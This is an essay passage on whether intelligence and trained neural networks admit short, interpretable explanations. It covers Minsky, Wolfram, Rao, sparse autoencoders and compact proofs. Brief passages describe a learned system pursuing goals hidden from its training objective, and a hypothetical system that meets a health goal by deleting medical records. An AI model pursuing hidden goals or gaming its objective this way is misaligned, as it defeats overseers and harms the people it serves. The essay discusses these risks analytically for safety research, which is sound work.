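A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that its title is too strong, because the number of parts in a model matters. A model with five unlabelled quantities is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable in practice. This seems right, and it means that logic would keep its advantage only if a logical model of the whole world could stay small, which is unlikely, judging by Cyc.

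### Whether elegance brings safety

In an essay, Wyeth examines the hope that someone could write a beautiful algorithm for intelligence and thereby make it safe. He thinks a fairly short algorithm is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise.

Wyeth argues in part that a fully compressed file looks random. If learning is a kind of compression, a system that has learned a great deal will look random too, except to a machine that can run it. He also cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn complex sequences must be about as complex as those sequences. He applies this to language models, which can learn new patterns from the text they are given without changing their weights. The trained model, with its billions of weights, does this learning, not the short code that trained it.

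Wyeth calls his essay "intuitive speculation", and the comparison with noise describes a limit that real systems may never approach. Today's networks contain many redundant weights, and systems that have to answer quickly have a reason to stay redundant. For example, Cyc works out chains of locations in advance and stores the results, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. This redundancy leaves patterns that people might find.

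His conclusion about safety doesn't depend on the comparison. A short program can pursue a dangerous goal, and if the program learns, its code may not show what goal it will end up pursuing. A language model's training code specifies exactly one objective, predicting the next word, but the resulting model may contain processes that work towards something else. Wyeth expects the simplest algorithms for intelligence to have this problem too. He still thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would help, because designers could choose a better objective, but he sees no safety benefit in merely making the code shorter.

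### Ways to keep such a system checkable

Some critics of neural networks reply that engineers should restrict how they build AI. Programmers who need secure software use languages and patterns that make proofs easy, since it can be hopeless to prove anything about an arbitrary program afterwards. Even tiny programs can be too hard for mathematicians to analyze. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that every starting number leads to 1. A trained network might contain a computation that is just as hard to analyze, so these critics want construction methods that never produce one.

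To succeed, such a method would have to learn as much as a neural network does and keep its guarantees while learning. Its designers would also have to state exactly what to prove. They can define what it means for a program never to read outside its own memory, but "will not harm people" has no comparable definition. Narrower guarantees may be easier. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests that strict bounds on an AI's probabilities could stop anyone from manipulating it with a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. But the commenter adds that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will kill you, and that safety requires blocking *every* type of failure.

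A more modest hope is that a learner could store its knowledge in a known format, perhaps as a billion concept entries with specified links between them. People could then look up what it had learned about tyres and ignore the rest. For this to work, someone would have to correctly label concepts that the system had formed by itself, which is Wentworth's problem again. The format would also have to hold knowledge that is hard to put into words. Lenat and Marcus concede that it may be impossible to express what a cat looks like, even in English.

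Forcing a network into a readable format may also make it much less capable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* considers making most of the network's connections inactive, or searching for symbolic programs instead. It argues that pursuing either approach mildly leaves the system almost as messy as before, while pursuing it aggressively severely reduces what the system can do. It estimates that a useful degree of sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, which would raise the cost of the $800 *nanochat* model to between $80,000 and $800,000. It allows that someone might find a workable setting in between.

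Others would accept unreadable knowledge as long as people can read the goals. For example, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI predicts the future with a vast mixture of programs that no one could inspect, but it receives its reward as a separate input. If researchers found a similar division in a trained network, they might replace its goals without deciphering them.

This would require the network to have such a division, and next-word prediction doesn't require one. A readable goal must also refer to things in the world, which the system knows only through its unreadable knowledge. Suppose the goal is to keep people healthy, but the system's concept of health is really the absence of medical records. The goal would look harmless, but the system could satisfy it by deleting records. People would therefore have to understand the concepts in the goal and check that they keep their meaning as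 the system learns. That is still far less work than reading everything the system knows, so of these proposals, legible goals fit best with the view that the contents of a mind are too numerous to read.

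## The view that general intelligence is many specialised parts

Sutton and Byrnes expect a short learning rule to account for most of intelligence. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, thought no such rule existed. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from our "vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". If he was right, people can understand an intelligent system only by studying its parts one at a time.

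### Minsky's society

Minsky describes a mind made of *agents*, processes too simple to have any intelligence of their own. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks, though none of the agents involved has a concept of a tower. An agent called Builder switches on three others: Begin picks a spot for the tower, Add puts another block on top, and End determines when the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely on agents that see, grasp, move and release.

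Minsky also explains how agents settle conflicts, using an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget poured water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one while children watched. Younger children typically said there was now more water, while older ones said the amount was the same. On Minsky's account, a younger child has an agent that compares heights, and it overrides the agent that compares widths. An older child compares no better but has gained a manager. When height and width disagree, the manager uses an agent that stores the memory that nobody added any water. Minsky thought that much of mental growth consists of adding such managers.

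His later book *The Emotion Machine* (2006) argues that a mind needs many parts because every method fails somewhere, and a mind with several can switch methods instead of getting stuck. This is sensible, but Minsky offered designs for how a mind could work, not experiments showing that ours works that way.

### Evolved modules

Evolutionary psychologists have tried to show that human intelligence is made up of many specialised parts. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that opposes their view, quotes a summary of it in which the mind is "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". These programs handle problems our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing mates and watching for predators.

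Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who did most to popularise this view, argued in *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994) that a purely general learner could not have survived. What counts as a mistake differs between choosing food and choosing a mate, so no single measure of error would work for both. Some facts are also impossible to learn in one lifetime, such as the higher rate of inherited disease among the children of siblings. And a learner that considers every option faces too many of them, since 100 possible actions at each step make ten billion possible five-step plans.

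Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must say which cards they would turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Primer* (1997), Cosmides and Tooby report that fewer than 25% of people get it right. When breaking the rule means cheating, as when someone takes a benefit without meeting its condition, 65% to 80% get it right. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have an evolved program for detecting cheats.

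These arguments show that a mind needs more than a learning rule, but much of the rest could be drives and error signals, which Byrnes already places outside his short core. General learning could also explain the card puzzle results, since people deal with permissions and obligations every day and would therefore become better at checking those rules than rules about letters and numbers.

Brain damage provides more direct evidence of specialised parts. Injury to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart, although they still recognise objects. A much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares faces. The main regions of the cortex also lie in the same places in almost everyone. But regions can become specialised after birth. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces,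 which suggests that experience tunes the face region. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on tasks such as reading braille. Some blind people navigate by the echoes of clicks, and brain scans from 2011 showed that they process these echoes mainly in the visual cortex. As with the rewired ferrets, the incoming signals seem to determine much of what a region does.

An adult brain therefore has many specialised parts, but a general learning rule may have made a large share of them.

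### Two meanings of "compact"

The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* calls general intelligence compact, or "non-composite", if some method that isn't a combination of many narrow ones can handle real-world problems efficiently. The essay accepts that brains make many of their own parts, but still counts this as evidence against a single general method.

Whether a program is composite is a separate question from how short its description is. Suppose a program contains a separate method for each of a thousand games. If people wrote every method by hand, the program is composite and its description is long. If a short script produced the methods by practising each game against itself, the program is just as composite, but the script and the rules of the games are enough to describe it. A chess program that scores every position with one formula containing a million fitted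 numbers has no separate methods, but writing it down takes millions of bits. The essay does not count AIXI as compact, even though AIXI has a short definition.

According to the essay, if one undivided method makes all predictions, a better way to predict the weather should also help predict share prices. If a mind is instead an ensemble of narrow methods, it must learn each field separately, and progress would be slower and more expensive. The essay leans towards the ensemble view because people seem to acquire skills by growing dedicated circuits for them, but it describes itself as "exploratory and unconfident".

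A commenter objected that some agents have a fixed stock of special-purpose methods, while others can produce new ones when needed. The essay's author replied that the ensemble was always meant to produce its own parts. This is a large concession, because the procedure that produces the parts could be short, as Sutton would expect. The remaining claim is that improving the procedure would help the agent learn new skills faster but would not transfer to the skills it already has.

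The essay also suggests that the more regular the world is, the more one undivided method can achieve. The same commenter doubted this, and imagined a search for the highest points on a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. Anyone who knows where the spikes are can do very well, but has to deal with each one separately. The commenter guessed that the world has simple principles, but that historical accidents make them show up differently in different places. The best learner might then be a general method for producing specialists.

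### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question with more concrete predictions. Their main exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with a live debate in 2011, and MIRI collected it in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself extremely quickly.)

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed for at least a decade. In 1998, Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he concluded that many small insights must matter. In reply, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, cited research by the biologist Orr that challenged the idea that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

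By 2008, Hanson was defending Lenat's Cyc. Lenat's earlier program EURISKO had searched for its own rules of thumb, and Hanson summarised the lesson Lenat took from it as "architecture is overrated; AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little." Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from vast content and computing power, and only slightly from new architectures. He therefore thought it very unlikely that one team could find an idea that took its AI from tiny to dominant within weeks. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he reasoned that most of the value of tools lies in specific ones, and that both organisms and industries progress through many small improvements.

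Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work would matter most, and that a team with them might pull ahead very quickly. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one person can. Hanson replied that language and culture could have come from several modest changes to the brain. Yudkowsky also held that Cyc contained no knowledge about the real world.

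Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions, points out that modern AI systems don't need to import Cyc's knowledge, and that Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. A comment on the essay reads Hanson as predicting that each skill would need its own custom engineering. On that reading, the success of one method trained on more and more computing power counts heavily against him.

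But Hanson was right that content and computing power would matter enormously. Language models get their content from huge amounts of text, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has attributed GPT-4's advantage over earlier models to many small improvements. This progress also didn't depend on the deep theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky had hoped for. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, Yudkowsky called it some evidence in favour of people who expected progress from scale, but not enough to convince him that a much larger version would match humans. He has since said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems need.

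Hanson seems to have been right about how much an intelligent system has to know, but wrong to think that people would have to supply that knowledge. The record so far fits Sutton's view better than either man's.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar argument in public in December 2025. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, where people lack the memory to search through many possible moves and computers easily beat them. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at length.

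Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he claims that brains, like the large networks his company trains, are approximate Turing machines, so given enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. As evidence, he points out that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of the dispute disappears once the different meanings of "general" are separated.

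| Are humans "general" in this sense? | Hassabis | Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| They act well in every computable environment | No, that would be universal intelligence | No |
| They could learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data | Yes, approximately | Doubtful, and beside the point |
| They can learn a wide range of useful tasks | Yes | Yes, within the range that evolution prepared them for |

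We can't learn much about minds from either side's favourite argument. An old desktop computer is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. The sliver of possible problems that a brain can learn to solve is tiny mainly because most possible problems have no pattern, and no one needs to learn those. Stating a patternless rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of sixty yes-or-no inputs takes 2^60 bits, about 300 times as many as Zador's estimate for listing every connection in a brain.

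The real disagreement is in the last row, where Hassabis has the better case. Byrnes's example of particle physics suggests that evolution prepared people for a very wide range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks than on many. That holds if the tasks have nothing in common, but if learning one task helps with another, a broad learner doesn't have to divide its effort so thinly.

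LeCun, however, thinks intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. That is itself a short general principle, so he is not defending Minsky's society. The paper recommends one broad approach, in which systems learn a model of the world from raw data, and proposes judging these systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks.

### One family of networks

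The success of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is the most important new evidence since Minsky wrote. With modest changes, they now handle language, images, code and mathematics, which earlier researchers usually treated as separate problems needing different methods. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called such models general intelligence. He added that they still could not learn from experience.

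This is strong evidence against the idea that each skill needs its own hand-built machinery, but much weaker evidence against specialised parts, since training may create thousands of them inside one network. Physical skills are an exception so far. In February 2026, LeCun said that no robot could yet do what a cat can, and that methods that predict text well fail on continuous, noisy data such as video (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). If he is right, general intelligence will need at least two methods, though two is still far fewer than Minsky expected.

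ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.50%. In September 2026, the foundation published two scores for a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, which control how much of a long history, and which parts, stay in the model's input as it works.

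The same model scored 37 points higher with different software around the network. Part of that software, context management, resembles one of Minsky's managers because it helps the system use abilities it already has. The higher score is some evidence against a single undivided process, at least for current systems.

However, it is weak evidence against a short set of general principles. Any long task requires keeping track of what matters, so a component that does this is less specialised than a module for recognising faces or detecting cheats. A learning rule and a memory manager would still be a short list. Astra's near-perfect score doesn't prove generality either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial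 general intelligence. Researchers could learn more by using the same context management on very different kinds of long task. If each kind needed its own manager, Minsky's view would look much stronger.

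## The view that trained models have no short explanation

Minsky expected a mind to have many parts, which he called agents, each with a job that a person can name. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of Wolfram Research, doubts that training usually produces such parts. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training selects computations that happen to give the right answers, and that in general nobody will be able to explain why they work.

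### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram wanted systems that can learn but are simple enough to draw. His main example, the rule array, is a grid of black and white cells. The top row is the input. In each later row, one of two fixed rules determines each cell's colour from the row above. Training selects the rule for each cell, so these choices play the role of a network's weights.

In one experiment, each cell's color depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. Under Wolfram's rule 4, a cell turns black only if the middle one alone is black. Under rule 146, it turns black if all three are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. The top row contains a single black cell, and the goal is a black pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps and then vanishes.

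The training procedure picks a cell at random, switches its rule, and keeps the change unless it moves the pattern's lifetime further from 50. This crude method works reliably.

A person could solve the task by reasoning. If every cell uses rule 4, the black cell repeats straight down forever. Switching one cell to rule 146 where the column should end stops it, because that rule produces white when only the middle cell is black. Random changes usually miss this solution. Some runs produce fairly simple alternatives, but most end with sprawling, irregular patterns that die out at the right moment for no visible reason, and the patterns differ from run to run.

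Wolfram got similar results when he trained rule arrays to compute a numerical function, using the position of a black cell to represent the number. After 50,000 random changes, the answers were almost always accurate, but he could see no mechanism behind them. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were there and fitted.

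These experiments show that training can succeed without producing a readable solution, even when one exists. But Wolfram judged the arrays mostly by looking at pictures of them, so he could have missed mechanisms that the pictures don't make visible. Some of the mess also comes from the learning rule. When he started from a uniform grid and always made the change that helped most, he got a slow but orderly solution to a lifetime task, though the same method got stuck on the numerical function. Networks trained by other methods may therefore be less messy.

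### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram attributes the mess to *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result much faster than by carrying out every step. The motion of a falling object is reducible, because the distance it falls is proportional to the square of the time, so we can calculate how far it has fallen after ten seconds without working through the first nine. Wolfram thinks most processes that look complicated have no such shortcut, even if their rules are very simple.

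The Collatz rule, the program described earlier that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1, seems to behave this way. Starting from 26, it gives 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it gives 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, 47 and 142, and keeps rising and falling for more than a hundred steps after that.

| Starting number | Steps to reach 1 | Highest number on the way |
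|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 40 |
| 27 | 111 | 9,232 |
| 28 | 18 | 52 |

The rule fits on one line, but no known formula gives the number of steps for every starting number. The usual way to find that number is to run the procedure.

Parts of the process do have shortcuts. A power of two is halved at every step until it reaches 1, so 1,024 takes ten steps. Any number above 1 that is one more than a multiple of four falls below its starting value within three steps, because 4n + 1 becomes 12n + 4, then 6n + 2, then 3n + 1. Wolfram calls such exceptions "pockets of computational reducibility". He believes that every irreducible system contains some, and regards the laws of physics as examples. He therefore expects trained models to have regularities too, but doubts that they will necessarily concern anything people want to know.

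Running a trained network on a single input is usually quick, so it needs no shortcut. Irreducibility would matter for claims about *all* inputs, such as the claim that a model never gives instructions for making a weapon. Without a shortcut, checking this claim would require trying every input, and there are far too many.

Wolfram concludes that there is a trade-off between systems people can understand and systems that make full use of computation, and he thinks it unlikely that machine learning would have succeeded if its systems had to be understandable. His experiments don't establish this. The 50-step task has a solution that anyone can follow, so the task didn't require the irregular patterns his search produced. Experiments on small grids of cells also can't show whether language or vision requires irreducible computation.

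### Short programs that nobody understands

Even if training favoured the shortest program for a task, people might still not understand the result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes this point in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) by imagining that P equals NP, which most experts think is false. It would mean, roughly, that a computer could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. We could then find the smallest logic circuit (a network of simple electronic gates) for a task such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities, but we "would have no clue why that circuit works."

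Wolfram's essay contains a small example of this. He searched for the smallest rule arrays that compute a function of three inputs, which is true when either the first input is true or at least one of the other two is, but not both. Each cell in these arrays tested either whether both of its two inputs were true or whether exactly one was. The smallest arrays had no obvious structure. An array he built by hand from the function's formula was easy to follow but considerably larger.

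Ryan Williams, another computer scientist, replied to Fortnow that if P equalled NP, we could also find the shortest proof that the circuit does what we want. The proof might be incomprehensible, but software could check it. Fortnow accepted that we could then answer any question about the circuit, perhaps without understanding how it works. For many safety purposes, such answers would be enough, since a guarantee that a system never does something is useful even to a person who can't follow the proof.

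Fortnow also suggests asking capable AI systems to explain themselves. Google Translate had used male pronouns for the mathematician Vera Sós in an obituary. ChatGPT corrected them and, when he asked why, answered that Vera is a female name. A reader asked how he knew that this was the real reason and not more plausible text. Fortnow admitted some circularity. A model's account of itself needs checking against what happens inside it, so it can't replace an explanation of the mechanism.

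### Rao's theorem

A theorem in Shrisha Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) seems to prove that complicated models have no short explanations. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f and that people can understand. He proves that if g's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than f's by more than a fixed margin, g must give a different output from f for at least one input.

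To prove this, suppose that g matched f on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g was simpler.

This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and rules out very little. Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits and outputs whether the number of ones is even, but gets one patternless input wrong. An exact description has to identify that input, which takes about 1,000 bits. The explanation "it checks whether the number of ones is even" is much shorter. By Rao's theorem it must be imperfect, but it is still excellent, because it fails on only one of the 2^1000 possible inputs.

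The theorem also doesn't imply that a model with a billion weights needs a billion numbers to explain it, since a model can be much simpler than its number of weights suggests. For example, reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the model's output if their connections move with them. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, so about 8,500 bits of the model's file record an arbitrary choice among them.

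Rao treats an explanation as understandable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. Fortnow's smallest circuit could meet this condition without helping anyone. Many useful explanations don't try to reproduce the model's outputs. For example, the statement that a medical model ignores a patient's postcode describes one property, and it can be exactly true however complicated the rest of the model is.

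An explanation can also cover only some of a model's inputs. For example, when x is near 100, the square root of x is very close to the line 10 + (x − 100)/20. At 104 the line gives 10.2, and the true value is 10.198. At 400 the line gives 25, and the true value is 20. Rao proves that, for a given level of complexity, the best local explanations have on average no more error than the best global one. But someone who worries about how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations needs to know where a local explanation fails.

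The error of an approximate explanation can have a guaranteed limit. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replace part of a language model with a more readable stand-in and calculate an upper bound on how much the two can differ over a range of inputs. Such bounds are not always low enough to be useful, but they help people decide how much to trust an explanation they know is imperfect.

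Rao concludes more broadly that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. But the short proof rules out only zero error. Showing that the error can't be negligible would require knowing how fast it shrinks as explanations get longer.

Rao estimates the length of an explanation of a smooth function by dividing the range of each input into intervals and listing one output for each combination. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 entries and twenty inputs need 10^20. But some smooth functions of twenty inputs have much shorter descriptions, such as "add the twenty inputs". The size of the table is therefore no evidence that a particular trained model lacks a short explanation.

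### Description length as a test

If explanations are approximate, people need a way to compare them. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) use description length. They prefer the explanation that, for a given level of accuracy, lets someone send a record of a network's activity in the fewest bits.

They illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as 768 numbers. Stating each number to a precision of seven bits takes 5,376 bits per token. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes the same activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. One such dictionary has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. For each active feature, the message must state its strength, in seven bits, and which feature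 it is, in log₂ 25,000 or about 14.6 bits. The total is

65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

This comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, which recovers only 93% of the variation in the original numbers. The comparison also leaves out the dictionary, which the friend needs too. At seven bits per number, the dictionary would take about 134 million bits, and the autoencoder would save that many bits after about 34,000 tokens.

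Having fewer active features doesn't always make the message shorter. At the extreme, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is active at a time. Identifying that entry takes about 1,999 bits, so by the same formula the message is 2,006 bits long. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) A dictionary like this would memorise texts without showing what they have in common.

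Ayonrinde and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different sizes and compared those that reproduced the images equally well. Small autoencoders learned fragments that meant little by themselves, and very large ones learned something close to whole digits. A medium-sized autoencoder gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is some evidence that short descriptions can also be meaningful to people.

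However, besides a short description, they wanted people to be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the results. Otherwise, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider more than 312 million pairs of features. This condition deals with Fortnow's problem by excluding short descriptions whose parts can't be understood separately. But the test still applies only to a network's activity. The way the network computes one feature from another could be obscure even if the features themselves are easy to understand.

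### Compact proofs

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's computation by using it to prove how accurate the model is. Anyone can prove a small model's accuracy by running it on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who understand how a model works should be able to prove something similar with much less computing. An irreducible process would not allow this kind of shortcut.

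Researchers trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend more to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

They turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and an argument that the bound is never too high. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The results below are averages over the 151 models.

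| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the model | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| The attention pattern as well | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It uses the fact that a model that is right about certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, must also be right about the sequences that combine them. The shortest proof saves more work by treating many small numbers as a group and assuming the worst case for all of them, which lowers the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that matched the explanation more closely.

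A short explanation can therefore account for these models' accuracy. But picking the largest number has an obvious short solution, so this is a favourable case for finding such an explanation.

The main difficulty was the part of each model that the explanation left out, which looks like random noise. A proof has to allow for all the small errors pushing in the same harmful direction. If each of ten errors can be as large as 1 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total of 10, though ten errors of size 1 with random signs would typically add up to about 3. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model separately, the worst case became so bad that the guarantee was useless.

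They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. This would partly support Wolfram, because a model could have a simple main mechanism and still work reliably for reasons nobody can state briefly. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of strict guarantees.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test any explanation of a model's mechanism, because they reward accuracy and simplicity and expose explanations that only restate the facts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had described part of such a network by going through every input, but the paper rejects this as an explanation because it compresses nothing.

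Compact proofs have also helped to settle a disagreement between two teams about how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) could not get a useful guarantee from either team's account, but found structure that both had missed. For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, the new explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the rest, so the explanation may be incomplete or may not fit every network.

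Researchers had to devise these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single set of features. The proof assumes that each unit responds only to its strongest feature and treats the influence of the other features as error.

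In one layer of a small language model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature for each unit preserved about 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Crosscoders trained to reduce interference between features raised this to about 60%. The method gives meaningful limits within a single layer, but the total error is still too large to guarantee anything about a whole model. As with Kolmogorov complexity, failing to find a short proof doesn't show that none exists.

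## Whether the world's regularities are simple

What a trained model has to predict partly determines how short an explanation of the model can be. If a few short laws govern the world, a good model of it might be short too. The success of physics is the best evidence that such laws exist.

### Wigner's puzzle

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) described the success of mathematics in physics as close to a miracle. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it later proved accurate to better than one ten-thousandth of a per cent. The first rules of quantum mechanics came from simple cases such as the hydrogen atom. They assumed regular cycles that helium's electrons lack, so they made no sense for helium. Yet the mathematics built on those rules gave helium's lowest energy level to within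 one part in ten million. A third theory, which owed almost nothing to experiment, predicted a small effect called the Lamb shift to better than one part in a thousand.

Newton's law of gravity shows how much a simple formula can add to rough data. The law says that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so gravity there should be 60² (3,600) times weaker. If the power were 2.01 instead of 2, gravity would be about 3,750 times weaker, a difference of 4%. Newton's data could barely have distinguished the two powers, and the whole number turned out to be right.

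Wigner found the effectiveness of mathematics in physics unreasonable because mathematicians had developed many of the concepts for their own sake. Nothing in experience suggests complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but quantum mechanics can hardly be formulated without them. He also noted that Newton's law is simple only to a mathematician, since it uses a second derivative (the rate at which a rate of change is changing).

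He distinguished sharply between laws and initial conditions. The laws of mechanics let us calculate the accelerations of bodies if we already know where the bodies are, but they don't imply that the Earth exists or that the Moon's path is nearly circular. He thought this was why physicists are best at predicting the behavior of machines, where an engineer has fixed all the conditions that matter.

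The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, give an example of how much such conditions matter. The equation for the spread of heat fits on one line, but it contains a number for how quickly heat moves through the material. Suppose a block consists of thin layers, half of them a conductor with a value of 100 and half an insulator with a value of 1. For heat moving along the layers, the block's value is the ordinary average, 50.5. For heat moving across them, it is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or about 2. The law and the materials are the same in both cases, so the 25-fold difference comes only from how the layers are arranged relative to the heat flow.

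### Whether we only notice the successes

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) looked for explanations that would make Wigner's miracle less surprising. One is that people find what their methods allow them to find. He repeats a parable by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which some men fish with a net and conclude from their catch that the fish in the sea have a minimum size. Similarly, about 60% of physical constants begin with a 1, 2 or 3, mostly because of how we write numbers rather than because of a fact about nature.

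Hamming even doubts that Newton had much choice about the power of 2 in his law of gravity. In three-dimensional space, the surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so an influence that spreads evenly from a point must weaken with the square of the distance. This makes the law less mysterious, but the explanation relies on another simple fact, that space has three dimensions.

He adds that people choose mathematics to fit the problem, as when they invented vectors because ordinary numbers failed to describe forces. Science has also answered few of the questions people care about, such as what justice is. Together these points raise the serious objection that mathematics impresses us because we remember the places where it works. Hamming also considers whether evolution gave us minds suited to the world's laws, but there have been at most 20 generations since Galileo and Newton,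 too few for evolution to have had much effect. He concludes that all his explanations together are not enough to explain why mathematics works so well.

Physicists' choice of what to study can explain why textbooks are full of short laws, but not why Newton's law of gravitation proved 40,000 times more accurate than he could verify. Some of the world's laws do seem to be short, but we can't assume that the rest of the world is like the parts physicists chose to study.

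### Why physics might suit neural networks

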